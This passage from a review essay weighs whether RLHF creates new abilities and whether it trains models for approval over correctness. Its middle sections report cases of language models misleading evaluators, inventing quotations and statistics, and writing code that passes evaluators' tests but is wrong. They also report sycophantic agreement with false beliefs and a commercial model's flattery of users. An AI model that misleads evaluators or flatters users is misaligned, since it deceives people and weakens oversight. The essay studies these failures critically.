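Some of the programs were very short. Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. This could reconcile the hypothesis with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a small amount of information can produce most of the improvement while the last few points require much more.

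Post-training made good performance easier to reach. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to get its best score on GSM8K, but after post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for a small model called SmolLM3. However, the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

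The definition is an improvement, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program has to be. It also counts the information in a program but ignores the computation needed to run it. The rules of Go and a procedure for learning the game by self-play fit into a short program. That program would still count as short if it took months of computing to play superbly, although the ability did not exist before the training. Reinforcement learning with a simple automatic check could likewise fit into a short program and produce a new ability. A short program is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

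### What preferences add, and whether they need reinforcement learning

Human judges have usually preferred models trained with RLHF to SFT models built on the same base model. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a smaller gain on summaries of Reddit posts. Their judges preferred the model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, to the SFT model it started from 57% of the time, though with only 122 judgements the sampling error is about nine points either way. In the same study, training the SFT model to imitate the preferred summary in each pair brought no significant improvement. The useful information seems to lie in the comparison between the summaries, and much of it is lost when the model only imitates the preferred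 one.

That is an argument for preferences, but not yet for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues are best known for showing how to do without it. Their method, DPO, takes the exact solution to the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward. With π as the ideal model, and Z(x) as the number that divides the reweighted probabilities so that they add up to 1, the result is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

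Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is hopeless to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. With a the preferred answer and b the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the language model's probabilities in place of a separate reward. Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Reducing the loss to 0.31 would require shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000. The model trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't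 need to generate answers during training.

On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. These results seemed to support the view that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO is difficult to get right. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the team found no setting in which a publicly available PPO model did better than a base model with two worked examples, which suggests that the PPO models of the time were a weak baseline.

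### Why fresh samples help

PPO and DPO differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. PPO uses a separate reward model, and it is on-policy, meaning it learns from answers the current model has just generated. Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it learns from pairs collected earlier, often from other models. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy and offline training using DPO for both, again on Reddit summaries, with the same human comparisons, starting model, settings and number of training steps. For the on-policy version, they first trained a reward model on the human comparisons, then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the language model, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst.

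The on-policy version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of human data, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of on-policy training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO.

This is odd, because no person had judged the new summaries. The reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons, and drawing more samples adds none. Swamy and colleagues also proved that fitting a reward model and then doing reinforcement learning gives the same model as fitting the preferences directly, in the ideal case where the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

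They tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of training pairs made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimum easier to find. Reward models kept their advantage when all the summaries came from a single model, so learning from a wider range of data could not be the only reason for it. Reward models did predict unseen human choices better than DPO's implicit rewards, even with the same starting point and data, but that result still needed explaining.

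Swamy and colleagues favour a generation-verification gap as the explanation. For many tasks, a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a procedure for producing one, so it takes fewer examples to learn. Offline DPO has to learn the procedure directly from the comparisons, whereas on-policy training first learns the simpler rule and then searches only among models that do well by it. They also found that reward models much smaller than the language model were nearly as good as larger ones at picking the best summary from a batch, which supports this explanation.

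Their explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing a summary is hardly more complex than judging one. They first tested this with two-word summaries, and on-policy training added about one point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A model would have to know the reference summary to judge by ROUGE-L, and could then simply write it out. On-policy training brought no improvement in this test.

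These successful predictions support the explanation but leave room for doubt. A two-word summary gives any method little scope for improvement, and nobody measured the complexity of the rules directly. The evidence comes from one task and one family of fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute the explanation. The explanation is close to Leike and colleagues' 2018 assumption that evaluating work is easier than doing it, but it is about what a model can learn from limited data rather than what people can do.

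Other work also supports using a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit rewards were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst. They then used each to label fresh answers from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic chat benchmark, was 5.9% before training and 10.1% after offline DPO. Two further rounds on fresh answers raised it to 11.1% with implicit rewards and 13.9% with a separate reward model. Fresh answers helped in both cases, but most of the gain depended on how they were labelled. The later rounds also used new prompts, so this comparison is less controlled than that of Swamy and colleagues.

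Fresh samples have a more straightforward advantage when someone provides new judgements of them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed this case mathematically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their central idea is coverage, or how well a model's current answers represent those the ideal model would give. If the starting model rarely writes a good answer, most comparisons are between two poor ones, and the model learns little from them about what separates good from excellent. Each round of training makes good answers more common, so the next round of comparisons is more informative.

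The difference can be large. Let C be a number that grows as coverage gets worse, and let ε be the acceptable error. In the worst case, a method restricted to the starting model's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs on the order of C × log(1/ε). For an ε of 0.01, that is 10,000 × C against about 5 × C, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the model has a simple mathematical form and that each batch is large enough. It also assumes accurate new labels in every round, which in practice often means AI feedback because people are too slow. Kim and colleagues also showed that a carefully designed set of answers, chosen in advance, can give much of the same benefit, so the benefit comes from informative comparisons, and on-policy sampling is only a convenient way to get them.

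### Telling new ability from better use of old ability

On-policy training can thus beat offline training without giving the model any new ability. To show a new ability, an experiment would need to start from one base model and give it a fair chance, with good prompts, sensible sampling settings and SFT that took as much human labour as the preferences did. The test problems would need to be absent from the training data, and the score could not depend on style. Even then, a higher score on the first attempt would not be enough, because the starting model might have produced the right answers on a later attempt.

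If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it does so at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1%, the model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. Training that raised p from 1% to 60% would make the model far more useful, but only by making better use of an ability it already had. A stronger sign of a new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves reliably and the starting model fails to solve in many thousands of attempts. Multiple-choice exams are poor tests of this, because guessing among four options gives at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Programs or proofs that a computer can check are much better tests.

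The KL divergence also limits how new an ability can be. If the trained model always solves a problem, and its KL divergence from the starting model on that prompt is K, the starting model solved it with a probability of at least e^(−K). For a K of 10, that is about once in 22,000 attempts. RLHF that stays this close to the starting model cannot make it reliably solve a problem that it previously solved far less often than that. Whether a success rate of one in 22,000 counts as already having an ability is partly a matter of definition. For example, a model with a 90% chance of choosing the right token at every step of a 200-token proof would complete the proof less than once in a billion attempts.

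Tasks such as writing a humorous reply or a tactful letter have no correct answers to count, so the nearest equivalent is to compare the trained model's answer with the best of many from its starting model. Rafailov and colleagues did this on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a reward model to choose the best of 128 answers and GPT-4 to judge the results. A single answer from the model trained with DPO did about as well as the best of the 128, so on that task training mostly removed the need to generate the other 127.

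## The case that it trains for approval rather than correctness

RLHF rewards answers that labellers are likely to prefer, without checking whether they are right. This does little harm where labellers reliably spot mistakes. Where they don't, the training rewards wrong answers that look right as much as correct ones, and on a hard task, producing answers that only look right may be easier to learn. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raised this possibility in 2021, and several teams have since looked for it.

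### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument by distinguishing three rewards. The true reward measures what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Determining it may take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of one person who has a few minutes to judge. The training reward is the score used to train the model, usually from a reward model that predicts human verdicts. Training raises the training reward, and the developer hopes the true reward will rise too.

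Sometimes only the training reward rises. An early summarisation model trained on ROUGE, for instance, got high scores for barely readable summaries. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice that kind of failure. It is more worrying when the human reward rises as well because the reward model has learned the labellers' blind spots. If a confident tone sways labellers, the reward model will score confident answers highly, and a model trained against it will learn to sway other people in the same way. When the developer then asks people which model they prefer, the result will look like progress even if the answers are no more correct.

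Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen:

approval = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones. Total approval is 40% plus 20.5%, or 60.5%. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 65% of them, and changes nothing else. Total approval rises 12 points to 72.5%, though still only half of the answers are right. The 41% and 65% are close to what Wen and colleagues measured in one experiment, while the 50% and 80% are made up.

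### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, which used the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, which used the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, were small and are now old. The team fine-tuned each on examples and then trained it with PPO.

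The experiments used three training rewards. For reading, a task-specific reward model was trained to predict people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and a general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Because this reward was automatic, the programming experiment is not RLHF in the strict sense, but the reward imitated the evaluators well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

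The team hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Readers had three minutes per answer and the passage in front of them, but the passages average about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

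| Set-up | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three comparisons, but the rate of false approvals rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points in the two on reading and by 18.3 in the one on programming. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

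The last column also helps show which answers received the extra approval. When correctness is flat, approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and the evaluators' error rate, while rejecting one more right answer raises the error rate but lowers approval. On programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose far more than approval, which means evaluators also rejected more of the right answers. That training seems to have made it harder for evaluators to recognise both right and wrong answers.

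Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and 90% of the programmers, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

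The evaluators' comments give some idea of how training changed the models' output. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but before training this evidence was often irrelevant or supported the other answer. After training, the model invented plausible quotations and statistics and argued consistently for one side. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS but every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

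The team also ran a control that trained on true correctness instead. Correctness went up, and false approvals rose much less. So the persuasive wrong answers came from a reward that failed to capture correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They went through the original code to find out why.

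The code had cut the stories to at most 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples as not containing enough. The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model usually could not work out the answer from the shortened story, so it could learn little except how to make better arguments.

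Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up that used the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the story.

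That seriously weakens the reading results, but the replication was partial. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the task-specific reading experiment, the programming experiment or the human study. Each run took eight large processors about three days, and they had an academic budget. They thought the task-specific result would have the same problem, which is reasonable, since that reward model was not given the story either. They were less sure about programming. The original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

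In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with the forum version of their critique, the original team says it meant the supervision to be flawed. It argues that real people cannot check a long article every time a model answers a question about it, so a reward model without the article imitates them fairly. The team adds that many companies cut long inputs to save computation, and that it never prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions the missing article or the cuts, and that the earlier experiments it followed gave their judges some help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

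The reply is fair about intentions but weak on whether the set-up was realistic. Unlike a hurried person with the article, this reward model could not look up a quotation. The paper describes its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

Still, the corrected run does not show that training left the evaluators' judgement intact. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls, but the original claim was that approval had risen while accuracy stayed flat. When they put the cuts back, their model's accuracy stayed near chance during training, and nobody asked people whether its arguments had become more convincing. Nobody asked about the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the corrected run either. If those became as persuasive as in the original experiment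 with the same reward, users would meet slightly fewer convincing mistakes, but each mistake would be harder to catch. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would approve about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards.

The programming result stands for now, but its reward came from two easy tests, which the team had chosen to resemble the evaluators' own habits. Together, the two studies support the claim that training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot distinguish them from right ones, while the same method can make a model much more accurate when the reward model has the information it needs. Neither study measured how often the reward in commercial training fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

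### Agreement in the preference data

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is a simpler way to win approval and has been studied more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chat models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

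All five had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback was to blame. So Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. They then fitted a model of the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

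Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and each α is the weight labellers seem to give that feature. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the labellers' preference for agreement was mild.

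The effect of training on such a mixture is hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The more answers it picked from, the less likely the chosen one was to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards their tastes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed.

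The team also tested how well people resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote thousands of answers agreeing with it, and the team kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a short correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a demanding test, because the workers could not look anything up and the false answers had been selected for persuasiveness. The results show how well sycophancy can work when it is pushed further than an ordinary model would take it.

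Agreement is also hard to interpret because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), accounts for this by using a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

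| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, most of which Sharma and colleagues would have known, the preference for agreement was weaker where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The preference was much stronger on Chatbot Arena, and it almost vanished in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. These results are evidence that people don't always reward flattery, and they suggest that whom a developer asks, and how, matters a good deal. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models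 on these data. A model could also learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreement is rewarded, and then agree where it shouldn't.

### How a mild bias could grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when a bias in the comparisons makes a model more sycophantic. It starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which reweights the starting model's answers by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

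Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that don't. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the rest. Training changes the probability of agreeing by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / ( p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ )

Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀ and reduces it if m₁ is smaller, because m₁ − m₀ is the only factor that can be negative. If p is 20% and m₁ is twice m₀, agreement rises by 0.16/1.2, or about 13 percentage points, and the model ends up agreeing a third of the time.

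When the KL penalty is strong, comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When it is weak, a few very high rewards can dominate, so developers cannot rely on averages alone. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while agreeing answers have a reward of 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.3. With β at 10, training favours corrections. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.9 and m₀ is 2.7, so training favours agreement.

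Next, Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the labellers' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. For each such pair, P is the probability that labellers choose the agreeing answer, and the log odds are log( P / (1 − P) ). If labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the average of these log odds is the gap in average reward. This average can be negative even when labellers favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, because the strong preference for correction in one pair outweighs the weak preference for agreement in the other nine.

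A small reward gap can have a large effect. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in every such pair, and nothing else affects the reward. The gap is then log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.05, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree almost always. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little effect on a model that is already sure of the facts, since p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But with a multiplier this large, even a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time.

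Real training is less extreme, because many other qualities affect an answer's reward and developers stop long before the ideal solution. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of rewards, and a clean division between answers that agree and answers that correct. One theorem still holds when preferences do not quite fit Bradley–Terry, provided the bias is large compared with the misfit. The theory therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size.

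The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) made agreement more common as N grew, and on the other prompts it made agreement less common. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it was compared with. The best-of-N result is consistent with the theory but not very surprising, because the same scores were used to sort the prompts and pick the answers. The experiments also began with finished reward models, so they did not test whether labellers' bias had caused the higher scores for agreement.

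The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log( m₁ / m₀ ) if m₁ is larger than m₀, and 0 otherwise

In the example where m₁ is twice m₀, a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.035, which brings agreement back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, by KL divergence, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. They have not trained a model with it. The penalty also requires a way to detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and a developer with a reliable detector of that kind could already reward accuracy directly. The penalty looks most practical for questions with known answers, and training on those could give a model a general habit of disagreeing when it should.

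### When users supply the feedback

Most of the evidence so far concerns people whom a developer pays to compare answers. The developer can train these raters, give them instructions and more time, and drop careless ones. Users who click a thumbs-up button are not supervised this way. They also have a stake in the answer, since it may be about their own business plan or their side of a quarrel.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened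 its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, had said the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The update was an improvement by the measure most RLHF studies rely on, which is whether people prefer the new model.

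This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once. The case also partly supports RLHF, because the main reward had restrained sycophancy until something weakened its influence, so a training reward does not have to make a model sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but they doubt that experiments have shown the same for standard training on annotators' feedback.

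Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on people's judgements of answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a prompt will tend to share any misconception it contains, while a separate labeller often won't. They have not tested this. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, supports the conjecture only weakly, because the three datasets differ in many other ways, and Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies in conversations they had started themselves.

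A model can also become more sycophantic without any new training. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by placing a short profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. So a sycophantic answer in a finished product is not by itself evidence of what RLHF did.

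### Helping people to judge

Defenders of RLHF reply that developers don't have to rely on hurried, unaided judgement. Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that an explanation makes an answer easier to check, and developers can also give evaluators a model to help them find mistakes.

OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. OpenAI trained it using RLHF and code with deliberately inserted bugs. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors of the kind who supplied feedback for ChatGPT preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors. That preference proves little, since a critique can be persuasive and wrong. It is better evidence that CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. An ordinary version of ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught many more than the contractors.

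The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, five times the limit in Wen and colleagues' programming study, so extra time alone may not be enough. They wrote fewer comments without a model's help. The OpenAI team blamed their poor results mainly on how short their written reviews were, then on gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks. The team acknowledged that these contractors did not represent the best that people can do.

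It is less clear whether such help works against mistakes that training has taught a model to hide. Inserted bugs are put there by people, whereas the programs in Wen and colleagues' study came from training that favoured bugs people miss. Wen and colleagues criticise most work on helping evaluators for not testing that help on misleading errors. CriticGPT has not closed that gap, and a critic that learns from people's ratings could in principle pick up the same faults as the model it criticises.

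Another idea is to have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Results on reading questions like those in QuALITY have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two rounds of debate did not help people with hard questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help. Khan and colleagues' judges also had a tool for checking quotations. A tool like this would have exposed many of the things Wen and colleagues' model made up.

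Replacing people with an AI judge avoids the problem of their impatience, but the judge's instructions can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model against 20 such guides, and against 20 others that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. It was higher with the first set for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. But the average gap was only 3 percentage points, and the team had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, some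 differences were positive and others negative.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend that developers recruit a more representative range of people to make the comparisons, check whether the comparisons favour agreement with false claims, and reweight them before training. These precautions take little effort when somebody can check the claims. But reweighting won't help with the hardest questions, where labellers, critics and developers may all share the same mistake, because nobody knows which comparisons to correct.

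## Whether human judgement beats automatic rewards

Labellers miss mistakes and prefer answers that agree with them, but automatic scores also have faults. The claim that RLHF improves quality depends on whether a model trained on human judgements does better than the same model trained on automatic scores. Researchers first made this comparison on simulated robots and video games, which already had automatic scores.

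### Robots and video games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid the score from the program that was learning the task. Contractors read a description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within about five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices, and the contractors kept judging new clips as training went on. For comparison, the team trained other programs on the real score, and others on synthetic feedback, in which a computer always chose the clip with the higher real score. The synthetic feedback showed how much performance was lost by learning from comparisons instead of the score, apart from any loss caused by human error.

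On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons did almost as well as those trained on the real score. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better, although the comparisons contained no information that the score lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback on one task, a walking robot called Ant. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved to be useful guidance.

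The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each, and the results were mostly similar to those from synthetic feedback or slightly worse. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even programs trained on synthetic feedback never matched those trained on the real score. On Q*bert, the program trained on human feedback could not clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Human feedback did better on Enduro, a racing game where the player must overtake other cars. A program that starts by driving at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns little from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program trained on their feedback beat one standard algorithm trained on the score and roughly matched another.

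The score had an advantage in all these tests because it was also the measure of success. Human feedback could beat it only by being easier to learn from, and the team aimed to do nearly as well. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Christiano and colleagues then tried behaviour that the simulators did not score. They taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The evidence for this is a video, and the researchers did the judging themselves. People can also write a score for backflips. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a score that rises with the number of backflips in a given time, and credits it to Christiano and colleagues. So the experiment is good evidence that comparisons can save people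 the work of designing a score, but weaker evidence that no score would have worked.

The learned reward needed regular correction. When people gave all their comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations. The resulting programs, trained without the game score, beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and outplayed people in two, but some also exploited errors in the reward model.

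Writing a good reward for a robot is still difficult, and engineers often adjust it by trial and error until the robot behaves acceptably. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) call this a significant bottleneck in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They also criticise comparisons between two behaviours, because these don't show whether both were bad. In their method, people rate one behaviour at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. On standard robot simulations, it matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings or comparisons.

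### Training on word overlap

Language tasks have no built-in score, so researchers devised automatic ones. BLEU scores a translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with one written by a person, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both make it easy to compare systems, and it seemed natural to train on them too.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues first trained models to imitate human translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise a sentence-level version of BLEU. For a combination of eight English-to-French models, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average score went from 4.46 to 4.44.

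The team gave three possible reasons why reinforcement learning did not raise human ratings: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match what raters notice. Ratings of an older type of translation system allow a rough check of the second reason. That system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87, and the imitation-trained models gained about 0.18 rating points over it for each extra point of BLEU. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 rating points, but it added none. Google left reinforcement learning out when it tested the system on its own production data.

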